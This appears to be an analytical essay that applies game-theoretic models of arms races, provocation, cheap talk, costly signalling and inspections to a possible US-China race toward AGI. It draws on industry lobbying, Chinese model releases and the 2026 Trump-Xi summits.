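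Chinese model releases may be evidence that Beijing doesn't believe in a decisive prize. Zhou describes three leading models that Chinese companies released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. All three companies published the full weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run them. A government that thought its companies were about to win a decisive prize would be unlikely to let them give the models away. This openness may be changing. *China's Mythos Moment* notes a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. But such limits wouldn't prove that Beijing believes in a decisive prize, because a government might also impose them out of worry about what foreigners could do with the models.

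Several weak signals can produce a strong suspicion if an analyst wrongly treats them as independent. Suppose China initially sees a 20% chance that the United States is a believer. It then sees export controls, huge data centres and an order about superintelligence, and thinks each is 1.5 times as likely to come from a believer as from a government with ordinary motives. The first signal raises its estimate to 27%. If it treats all three as independent, the estimate reaches 46%, which is above the 40% at which a conditional type in the two-type model has to race. But a wish to lead a valuable industry could explain all three. If so, the second and third add little, and the estimate should stay close to 27%.

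### Did neither side expect AGI soon?

The Chinese government was probably not planning around AGI in 2024 and 2025. Its money went to applications, its AGI projects were small, and its officials explained the term in a modest sense. It is fair to say that the US government was not planning around AGI either, but some influential Americans expected it. A former presidential adviser thought AGI would arrive within a few years, and the companies doing most of the building were openly trying to reach it, though Trump's own adviser doubted a rapid take-off. The lack of government planning around AGI was certainly not common knowledge, because some Americans were already describing China as racing for AGI while specialists disagreed about whether it was.

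By late 2026 the statement is much harder to defend. Trump uses "superintelligence" as the official name for the technology, China has named AGI in its main economic plan, and the Party's theory journal has published a warning about human survival. None of these is a forecast of AGI by a particular date. But a government may not need much confidence in AGI to count as a believer. With the stakes assumed earlier, a chance of the prize above 6% was enough. Officials in either capital could easily have put the chance higher than that and still called themselves unsure.

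China's behaviour is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. Its state media already describe the United States as pressing ahead as fast as it can, and in the running example a conditional type that was sure of this would race too. Yet China's published plans put applications first. Perhaps China's leaders don't share the commentators' view of America, or think they would lose less than 30 by letting it pursue AGI alone. They may also lack the chips for a crash programme, or be running one in secret. In 2025 ChinaTalk suggested watching for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone. The tone has begun to change, but neither the Five-Year Plan nor the government's agenda for 2026 shows that kind of concentration.

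## Who spreads the belief that the rival is racing, and why does it work?

Governments learn about their rivals partly from people with their own aims. In Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War, which Baliga and Sjöström retell, Corcyra needed Athenian help against Corinth, and its envoys told the Athenians that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Corinth's envoys gave the Spartans a similar warning about Athens. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström show that a listener may still be manipulated even when he knows a troublemaker's motive and can discount what he hears.

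### A provocateur with a known motive

Baliga and Sjöström's model starts from the game in which each government's cost of racing lies between 0 and 100. With G = 10 and L = 60, each government races if its cost is below 20, and both race only 4% of the time. They add a provocateur in country A who, as everyone knows, always wants A to race and B to hold back. He knows A's cost but not B's. Before the governments choose, he can send a public message that costs him nothing. Their real-world example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000, which helped spark the second Palestinian uprising.

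The message has an effect, even though A already knows its own cost and B knows that the provocateur wants trouble, because he doesn't gain from making trouble every time. A provocation alarms B, which he dislikes, so he gains only if it makes A race when A would otherwise have held back. If A's cost is very low, A races anyway, and if it is high, A holds back whatever the provocateur does. He therefore provokes only when A's cost is in between, in this example between about 21.6 and 40.

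B can work this out, so B infers from a provocation that A is a waverer who is about to race. B then races at any cost below 60. A expects B to race with 60% probability, so A races at any cost below 40, as B expected.

Suppose A's cost is 30 and B's is 50. Without the provocateur, both would hold back and lose nothing. After a provocation, A would lose 36 on average by ignoring it alone and 26 by racing. B would lose 60 by ignoring it alone and 50 by racing. Both would be better off if they both ignored it, but a promise to do so proves little, because each wants the other to hold back whether or not it plans to race itself.

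The provocateur's silence is alarming too. Baliga and Sjöström compare it to the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog doesn't bark at an intruder because it knows him. If the provocateur says nothing, B can conclude that A is not a waverer. Waverers would all have held back if the provocateur had not existed, so ruling them out raises the chance that A will race from 20% to 26%. Both governments then become slightly more willing to race.

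| | Both hold back | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| No provocateur | 64% | 4% |
| A provocateur in A | 46% | 16% |
| A provocateur in each country | 40% | 20% |

With other distributions of costs, a second provocateur can make peace more likely, because what he reveals about B makes A harder to provoke. But having one provocateur always leaves both governments worse off than having none. Even a government in A that wanted to race all along is worse off, because its rival is now more alarmed.

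The effect has limits. There is always another equilibrium in this basic model in which nobody listens to him. He also needs waverers to work on, so he is superfluous when costs stop at 50 and everyone races anyway. If he misjudges his own government, B may race while A holds back, which is the worst result for him. A campaigner for restraint has no comparable power in this game. Everyone knows he would always send the calming message, so it carries no information. (In a game of chicken, campaigners for restraint can have an effect, but they make the rival bolder and their own government back down.)

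A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström show that if B's leader gains enough popularity by reacting, the two governments can no longer settle on ignoring the provocateur. The popularity gain must exceed L − G, which is 50 here, and the result requires some further conditions on the distribution of costs.

### Leaders who lose office for being left behind

Baliga and Sjöström summarise a fuller model of such pressure, which they built with Lucca. Each citizen has a personal cost of racing and supports the leader only if, given that cost, the leader chose the best reply to the rival's choice. The model assumes that citizens who would always race outnumber those who never would, and that the median citizen's choice would depend on the rival's.

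A dictator keeps power whatever he does. The leader of a full democracy needs the median citizen's support, so he loses office if he races while the rival holds back, or holds back while the rival races. The leader of a limited democracy needs less support, and he loses office only if he holds back while the rival races. In that case, only the citizens who never want to race support him, and there are too few of them. If he races while the rival holds back, the citizens who always want to race are numerous enough to keep him in office.

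If holding office is worth 20 to each leader, the confidence he needs in the rival's restraint before holding back himself is as follows.

| Leader | Cost of racing 15 | Cost of racing 30 | Cost of racing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Full democracy | 72% | 56% | 33% |
| Limited democracy | 93% | 71% | 43% |

The leader of a full democracy leans towards doing whatever the rival is more likely to do. This makes two full democracies more peaceful than two dictatorships, but it can make a reluctant democratic leader quicker to race than a reluctant dictator when the rival looks threatening. The leader of a limited democracy, however reluctant to race, needs more confidence than either of the others that the rival will hold back before doing the same. Replacing either of the other regimes with a limited democracy therefore makes conflict more likely.

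The categories depend on what can get a leader removed from office, so a country with free elections can behave like a limited democracy on one issue. Anyone who makes falling behind China more politically risky for American leaders, without doing the same for an unnecessary race, pushes them toward behaving that way. Leading the Future, a campaign group launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". But racing is politically risky too. Opposition to data centres has been strong enough that the head of a Meta-funded group blamed it on Chinese propaganda.

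### How American companies argued for a race

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, argues that technology companies used the race with China to promote policies that benefited them. Lu covered much of the same history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

| Who | The argument | What they stood to gain |
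|---|---|---|
| Meta (2018) | Limits on facial recognition would put America behind Chinese companies | Lighter regulation |
| Scale AI | China was spending three times as much on AI | Defence contracts, including one worth $249 million |
| Palantir | Either America or its adversaries would own AI | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | California's safety-testing bill would let China take the lead | No compulsory tests for AI companies |
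| OpenAI (2025) | American AI had to prevail over Chinese autocratic AI | Data centres, government customers and looser copyright rules |
| Anthropic | China might become stronger if it built powerful AI first | Tighter limits on Chinese competitors' chips |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Freedom to sell chips abroad |

The last two companies drew opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, and each conclusion suited the company's business. That is a reason to discount their policy advice, but it doesn't show that either was wrong about China.

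The earliest claim about AGI in this history was one of the weakest. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Lu cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China published a national AI plan in 2017, but its stated aim was to lead the world in AI by 2030, not to build AGI.

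The argument later became routine. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then made the same link. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appealed to international competition in their advice on the Trump administration's AI plan. OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called in August 2026 for action to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

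It is harder to show that all this changed policy. The Pentagon's request for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, but ChatGPT appeared during those years and would have raised interest in AI anyway. Some of the most influential people had no product to sell. For example, several officials who designed the Biden administration's chip controls came from research institutes concerned about AGI, and many in that administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about misuse of AI narrowed into a worry that China would reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages".

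Under Trump, officials continued to talk about a race but often stopped tying it to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For him and David Sacks, winning meant getting the world to use American technology. So people who doubt that AGI is imminent can still promote a race, although it may be a race for customers.

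### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the proposal that came closest to an AGI race between governments. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

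In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found nothing in the 793-page report to support Helberg's claim. He wrote that the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in the sections recommending an American programme. The report also confused ChatGPT with the models behind it, and defined AGI both as matching people and as surpassing the smartest people at everything. Lovely compared the episode to the missile gap, but said he was not claiming that China had no AGI programme.

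A comment reprinted with the article offered some evidence against Helberg's warning. In it, the writer Gwern summarised reports from Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. After meeting officials, investors and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing, Hsu said there was no interest in an AI arms race, partly because the Chinese expected to catch up later. Hsu's denial carries more weight than Helberg's warning because he had usually argued that Americans underestimated China, but it is still one man's impression from late 2024.

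The government would carry out the programme through contracts with AI companies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed it, defended it on other grounds. He told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 he told an audience in Washington that China was doing better than Americans thought and that he assumed "their best is behind the curtain".

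This is a sensible rule for preparing against surprises, but it is a seriously flawed way to estimate what China is doing. Suppose an official sees a 20% chance that China has a crash programme and thinks American intelligence would detect half of all such programmes. If intelligence detects nothing, the estimate should fall to 11%. But if the official assumes that China always hides its best work, the estimate stays at 20%, and Chinese restraint cannot reduce it.

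The commission's work later moved towards ordinary uses of AI. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), a commission analyst, takes the Chinese term for AGI in its modest sense, as AI for goals such as factory productivity. In August 2026 Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. The listed topics of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) include data and the "AI tech stack", but not AGI.

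### Were the warnings right?

People with something to gain can also be sincere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, report that both Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei say a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI first. Altman and Amodei also supported the 2026 calls to slow down, which would be odd if they only wanted a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival was at stake, then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion. Starting the fund is consistent with either opportunism or sincere belief in what he wrote.

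Chinese progress since then has supported part of the warning. DeepSeek released R1 two months after the commission's report. Luong notes that in January 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined benchmark at about a quarter of the price. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report that American businesses already used Chinese models widely and that these models performed nearly as well as the best.

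But a country can build excellent models without racing for AGI. According to Luong, China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. The largest American model of that year took about 33 times as much computing power to train as the largest Chinese one. The House report also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a faster American build-up would give China more to copy. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

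### Voices in China

Chinese company heads have the same reasons as American ones to talk up a race, since they want money, chips and lighter rules, but there is little public sign that they do so in the same way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that people promote the strong version of the race almost exclusively in the West. Several Chinese executives call AGI their goal, but that is different from telling Beijing that Washington is about to reach it first. They may make that argument in private. Historians know how Soviet weapons ministries lobbied for programmes to match SDI largely from papers that an adviser kept.

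American warnings reach Chinese readers. In August 2026, Guancha reported the commission's claim that China's data might give it an advantage in the AI race, and accused the commission of hype. It quoted Denis Simon, a specialist on Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator. This resembles the provocation model, in which the rival hears the message and knows the sender's motive.

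One small piece of evidence suggests that American talk of a race weakens caution in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

### Where the model does not fit

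In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a provocateur influences his own government by alarming the rival. American companies mostly try to alarm their own government directly with claims about China, much as Corcyra's envoys tried to alarm Athens. The model doesn't cover why such claims would persuade anyone. Officials might lack better information, or they might fear the political damage from ignoring a warning that proved true. Sacks told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. If so, an official can benefit from repeating claims about China without believing them.

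The provocateur also wants the rival to hold back, so he chooses when to send his messages, and this is why they carry information. A defence contractor may do better if China races, because its customers then need more of what it sells. It would have a reason to warn about China all the time, and Beijing could learn nothing from constant warnings. The companies' record since 2017 fits constant warnings better than a few well-timed provocations.

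The largest difference is that the provocateur can only talk, while AI companies build the technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American. Their data centres would alarm China even if their executives never mentioned China. If Beijing treats that build-up as America's decision to race, then in the running example it will race at any cost below 60, even if everyone in the White House doubts AGI.

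## What could stop a race of this kind?

If two governments race only because each misjudges the other, saying so should not be enough to stop them, because a believer in AGI would say the same thing. Every government is better off if its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise of restraint should not convince anyone. Economists call such promises cheap talk because a government gives up nothing by making them and is not bound by them.

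### Talk that removes the middle

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this objection. They started from the model in which the cost of racing varies continuously and fear spreads until every government races. They then let each government say either "hawk" or "dove" before choosing. In the equilibrium they describe, governments sort themselves by cost:

- **Very tough** governments have the lowest costs and include all the believers. They say "dove" and then race.
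- **Fairly tough** governments come next. They say "hawk".
- **Peaceable** governments have the highest costs. They say "dove" and mean it.

If both rivals say "hawk", both hold back, because each now knows the other is not a believer. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both race. If both say "dove", the peaceful ones hold back and the very tough ones race.

A fairly tough government says "hawk" because it wants to know what its rival will do. Suppose costs run from 0 to 50, the loss from being left behind (L) is 60, and the gain from racing alone (G) is only 1, so the chance that a government is a believer is 2%. In one solution, the boundaries between the groups are at costs of about 9.3 and 13.2. A government with a cost of 12 then expects a payoff of −11.1 from saying "hawk", −11.3 from saying "dove" and racing, and −12.1 from saying "dove" and holding back if its rival also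 says "dove".

The boundaries come from two conditions. Let v, f and s be the shares of very tough, fairly tough and peaceable governments. At the lower boundary, a government must be indifferent between "hawk", which brings mutual restraint if the rival is fairly tough, and a false "dove", which lets it race alone against a peaceable rival. At the upper boundary, it must be indifferent between "hawk" and an honest "dove", which spares it many races but exposes it to the very tough. This gives

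f × (lower boundary) = s × G and (1 − 2f) × (upper boundary) = v × L.

Removing the governments with costs between 9.3 and 13.2 breaks the chain of fear that would otherwise make everyone race. A peaceable government that hears "dove" puts the chance of a very tough rival at 20%. If its cost is 14, it expects −12.1 from restraint and −13.2 from racing, so it holds back. Two governments with costs of 45 also hold back, though both would have raced without communication.

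| Chance of a believer | Both hold back without talk | Both hold back after talk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | No equilibrium of this kind |
| 2% | 0% | 55% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.02% | 0% | 93% |

Baliga and Sjöström prove that the last column approaches 100% as believers become rarer, but with these numbers it does so slowly. Once the chance of a believer exceeds about 8%, the two conditions have no solution. Even at 2%, there is a 27% chance that one government races while the other believes it and holds back. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that a mediator might succeed in some cases where direct talk fails, but they do not say which.

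The code is also strange for diplomats, because two governments can reassure each other by both sounding aggressive. "Dove" is informative only because some governments are willing to say "hawk", so it would carry no information if every government said it out of politeness. As with all cheap talk, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody listens. In the Nanjing experiment on preventive war, however, unenforceable chat halved the share of players who fought, so people may be easier to reassure than the model implies.

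### Talk about how near the prize is

In that model, the governments differ in how much they would lose by racing. Acharya and Ramsay instead asked whether communication helps when the governments have the same payoffs but interpret the evidence about the prize slightly differently. In their model, no government holds back without communication, no matter how reassuring the evidence is.

Acharya and Ramsay first let one government send a message, chosen from any finite number of options, and still neither government holds back. Suppose some message from A would persuade B to hold back. If A had found the evidence slightly more alarming and decided to race, it would send the same message, because it would lose 20 by racing alone and 30 if B raced too. B therefore cannot use the message to rule out that A has decided to race. This result covers the running example. Acharya and Ramsay also cite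 an earlier proof by Baliga and Morris that talk cannot change the outcome of the e-mail game.

Acharya and Ramsay prove a narrower result for two-way talk. If each government can send one of two messages, both still race as long as racing alone is only slightly worse than mutual restraint. With the running example's other payoffs, that difference, c − G, would have to be below (L − c)/7, or 4.3, but it is 20. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether two-way talk could prevent the race in the example. Acharya and Ramsay say that their condition may be stricter than necessary and that they don't know how far the result extends.

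Talk works in the first model because governments want different things from it. Believers and peaceable governments mainly want the rival to hold back, while those in between care more about learning what it will do. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, all governments face the same trade-off, so a rival can't tell the honest ones from the dishonest ones. One-sided talk could still help if a racing government preferred that its rival race too, since it would then have no reason to deceive the rival, but Acharya and Ramsay think this preference is unlikely.

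Diplomacy is therefore more likely to succeed under reading (a), where each side wonders whether the other is a believer, than under reading (b), where each knows that the other doubts AGI but a misunderstanding remains about higher-order beliefs. Even under reading (a), this kind of talk doesn't work if a government expects the full range of waverers and puts the chance of a believer at 20%, which is well above the limit in that case.

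### Going first

A government can also show restraint before its rival has to choose. When both choose at once, A can hold back with a suspicion of up to 40%. In the version of the game by Acemoglu and Wolitzky in which A moves first and B mistakes restraint for racing with probability m, the limit is

(c − mL) / ((1 − m)L).

| How often B mistakes restraint for racing | Highest suspicion at which A holds back |
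|---|---|
| Never | 50% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 1 in 6 | 40% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 0% |

The gain from racing alone does not appear in this formula because, if A races first, B sees it and races too. Going first removes the temptation to race but not the fear, so it helps most where temptation was the problem. With G at 20, going first doubles the suspicion A can tolerate, from 25% when both choose at once to 50%. With G at 1, the limit rises only from 49% to 50%. In general, going first makes restraint easier only if B misreads A's restraint less often than G/L, which is one time in six in the running example but one in sixty when G is 1.

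Very unreliable observation can be less dangerous than moderately unreliable observation. Suppose B begins with a 20% suspicion. If B mistakes restraint for racing 5% of the time, an apparent race raises its suspicion to 83%, and it races. If B makes this mistake 40% of the time and knows it, the same observation raises its suspicion only to 38%, and it can still hold back. Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit the political scientist James Fearon with this point. Poor information reduces the danger only if officials admit how poor it is, which American analysts found hard to do during the missile gap.

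For AGI, restraint by the American government would be easy to misread. Washington could decide against a crash programme while American companies kept building data centres, and Beijing might see no difference. If Beijing mistook restraint for racing half the time, Washington could not safely be the first to hold back, even if it suspected China very little. A Chinese decision to hold back might be just as hard to recognise, because outsiders already disagree about whether China's smaller clusters reflect a choice or a shortage of chips.

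The model also assumes that B can respond in time if A races. If A could win the decisive prize before B responded, going first would no longer remove A's temptation to race.

### Misreadings that nobody corrects

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, in which the governments take turns going first, a misreading can start a permanent race unless the misread government finds out. Suppose both are conditional types, each begins with a 20% suspicion of the other, and each misreads restraint as racing 5% of the time. In the first round, A holds back, but B thinks A is racing. B's suspicion rises to 83%, so B races when its turn comes.

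If A knows about B's mistake, it also knows why B is racing, so B's behaviour doesn't make A more suspicious. A keeps holding back until B reads its restraint correctly. One correct reading is enough to end B's mistake, because in this model a believer never holds back.

If A doesn't know about the mistake, it sees B race and has three possible explanations: B is a believer, B misread A in the first round, or A is misreading B now. A's suspicion rises to 72%, so A races as well. B learns nothing from this, because it already expected A to race. From then on, both race in every round, and neither can learn anything more from the other's behaviour, because two believers would act the same way.

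The race starts with B's misperception and becomes permanent because A is uncertain about what B saw. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this uncertainty "misunderstanding." They quote the historian Richard English on Northern Ireland, where each side dated the conflict from something the other had done.

The model gives a different result when memories are short, so that each new set of leaders knows only what the rival did last time and not how the quarrel began. A misreading still starts a race. But the more time the two sides have had to start one by mistake, the less a race reveals about the rival, and eventually a government tries restraint again. With the numbers above, this happens every seven rounds, and over the long run at least one side races in about 18% of rounds.

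Better observation helps little. If the governments misread each other only 1% of the time, they still race in about 14% of rounds, because an apparent race is then stronger evidence that the rival is a believer, and leaders wait 30 rounds before trying restraint again. The share never falls below 13%, however rare misreadings become. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which stopped and restarted for a century after 1851. Peace there did not require moderate leaders, since hard-liners negotiated the power-sharing agreement of 1957.

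Two of the model's assumptions fit AGI poorly. The model assumes that nobody mistakes racing for restraint, so seeing restraint once proves that a government is not a believer. A real believer might hide its programme, and a rival that knew this would be less reassured by seeing no sign of one. The model also assumes that the race lasts long enough for seven rounds of suspicion to wear off, and an AGI race might not.

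### Restraint that a believer would not copy

A government can make its restraint more convincing by holding back when doing so is dangerous. Kydd studied this in the reassurance game, in which two governments choose twice whether to race. Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain why a conditional type may hold back in the first round even if it would be too suspicious to do so in a single-round game. If its rival also holds back, the two can trust each other in the second round. If the conditional type races in the first round, it looks like a believer, and any rival will race against it in the second.

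In the running example, suppose both rounds count equally and each government puts the chance that the other is a believer at 55%. A conditional type expects −49.5 over the two rounds if it holds back in the first, compared with −55.5 if it races immediately. It therefore holds back, although in a single round it would do so only if it put that chance at 40% or less.

The signal also has to be one that a believer would not send. Suppose that a believer gains 50 from racing alone, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. It could hold back in the first round to win its rival's trust and then race alone in the second. At a suspicion of 55%, this trick is worth −40.5 and racing openly is worth −37.5, so the believer races openly and reveals its type. Below 50%, the trick is worth more than racing openly, so one round of restraint no longer distinguishes a believer from a conditional type. Above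 62.5%, even a conditional type finds restraint too dangerous. One round of restraint therefore separates the two types cleanly only in the narrow range between 50% and 62.5%.

A government that thinks AGI is decades away could show this convincingly by agreeing not to build the very largest training clusters. It would lose little, while a government that expects AGI soon would be giving up a decisive advantage. But ordinary AI services also need a lot of computing power, so even a doubtful government might lose a lot by accepting such a limit. Refusing it would then be weak evidence of what a government believes about AGI.

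Acharya and Ramsay suspect that costly signals would often work where talk fails, but they did not model such signals. They point out that even if costly signals worked, that would not show that diplomacy alone can overcome fears about higher-order beliefs.

### Inspections

If inspections let A verify that B was not racing, B's expectations about AGI would not matter. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to open their nuclear facilities to inspectors for the same reason. But in one of Baliga and Sjöström's models, openness makes an attack more likely.

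In this model, a major power, A, decides whether to attack a smaller country, B, which may have weapons of mass destruction. B does not know whether A is fearful or greedy. If A is fearful, it attacks when it thinks B is probably armed, to remove the threat. If A is greedy, it attacks when it thinks B is probably unarmed, because B would be easy to beat.

Suppose a fearful A attacks if it puts the chance that B is armed above 60%, and a greedy A attacks if it puts the chance below 30%. If B starts a weapons programme with a 40% chance of success and never reveals the result, neither kind of A attacks. If inspectors publish the truth, a fearful A attacks an armed B and a greedy A attacks an unarmed one. B may even enlarge its programme to deter a greedy A. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Saddam Hussein, who concealed both the weapons he had in the early 1990s and his lack of them later in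 the decade.

Ambiguity is useful only while B is unsure about A. If everyone knows that A is fearful, an unarmed B will invite inspectors to calm it, and A will take a refusal as proof of weapons. Two governments that race only out of fear, and know this about each other, would therefore gain from openness. But a government that suspects its rival of wanting to dominate it has a reason to hide how far behind it is. The benefit of ambiguity also depends on when A would attack. If a fearful A attacked whenever it saw more than a 30% chance that B was armed, and a greedy A whenever it saw less than a 60% chance, no level of doubt would keep both from attacking.

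The larger problem for AGI is that the model assumes perfect inspectors, who never certify an armed country as unarmed. Inspectors could count AI chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses. They would find it much harder to establish what a company is training on those chips, and a better training method can exist as a few pages of notes. A government with no AGI programme might therefore be unable to prove that it has none. Its rival could not treat a refusal to allow inspections as proof of a programme, and would get little reassurance if inspectors were let in.

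### The summits of September and November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in September 2026 and again in Shenzhen in November. If talk can create common knowledge, these meetings were a good opportunity, because each leader spoke in public and knew the other's officials were listening.

The September meeting began with a disagreement about China's position. On 24 September, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's remarks that day did not support this claim, as he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Meanwhile, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials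 had just held a first AI dialogue and were discussing guardrails in private.

The two governments then published accounts of their agreement that matched except for one word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for SI incidents, while China's State Council announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese release described in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) used "artificial intelligence" instead.

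Trump used the new term for all AI, so the difference may have been only branding. Still, the two sides did not publicly use the same name for what they were discussing, and neither account covered when, or whether, either government expected AGI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, described the purpose as preventing the misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)), which two governments can agree on without sharing any view about AGI.

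The cooperative mood did not last long in public. By 2 October, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after *Qiushi* published its warning about AI escaping human constraints, Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's Russian-language account attributes this appeal to Xi alone. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" in general.

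Trump described the meeting differently. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported his remark about joint guardrails as an agreement on "minimum guardrails". He said that he and Xi were both very interested in superintelligence but had not gone into a definition. Yet Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he had warned at the same talks that regulation could hamper innovation. A Chinese official would have had little evidence of what Trump had committed to.

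The meetings made it common knowledge that both governments say AI carries risks and are willing to discuss them. But the public accounts did not establish that either side doubts AGI or will refrain from a crash programme. Even a joint statement that neither expected AGI soon would have left them in the stag hunt of reading (c), where both racing and restraint are possible. A statement about what each side intended to build would have been more useful, but only if each could check the other's claims.

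Common knowledge about risk could still help, because the more dangerous both governments think racing is, the less sure they need to be of each other's restraint. But a government can call for human control without saying that racing is dangerous, because it may believe that it can race and stay in control. Xi has also said that AI should run "both fast and steady".

Warnings about powerful AI can also make a leader sound like a believer. Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is a believer, and that a believer would be twice as likely as a non-believer to say that superintelligence "may be too super", as Trump did the next day. China's estimate should then rise to 33%, which is still below the two-type model's limit of 40%.

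Washington's actions were less friendly than the talks. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the November meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. A doubter might impose such restrictions too. But a government that wanted to prove it was not racing for AGI could have offered to relax them, which a believer would be very reluctant to do.

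The incident channel may be the most useful result. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, governments recover from misreadings that both sides know about, and a direct line could make private misreadings known to both. The two governments set up the channel for AI incidents, such as a model breaking into another country's computers, and a call could keep an accident from looking like an attack. To prevent a race, they would also have to use it to ask about each other's build-ups. An American official would have to tell Beijing which new data centre had alarmed him, and so reveal what American intelligence could see.
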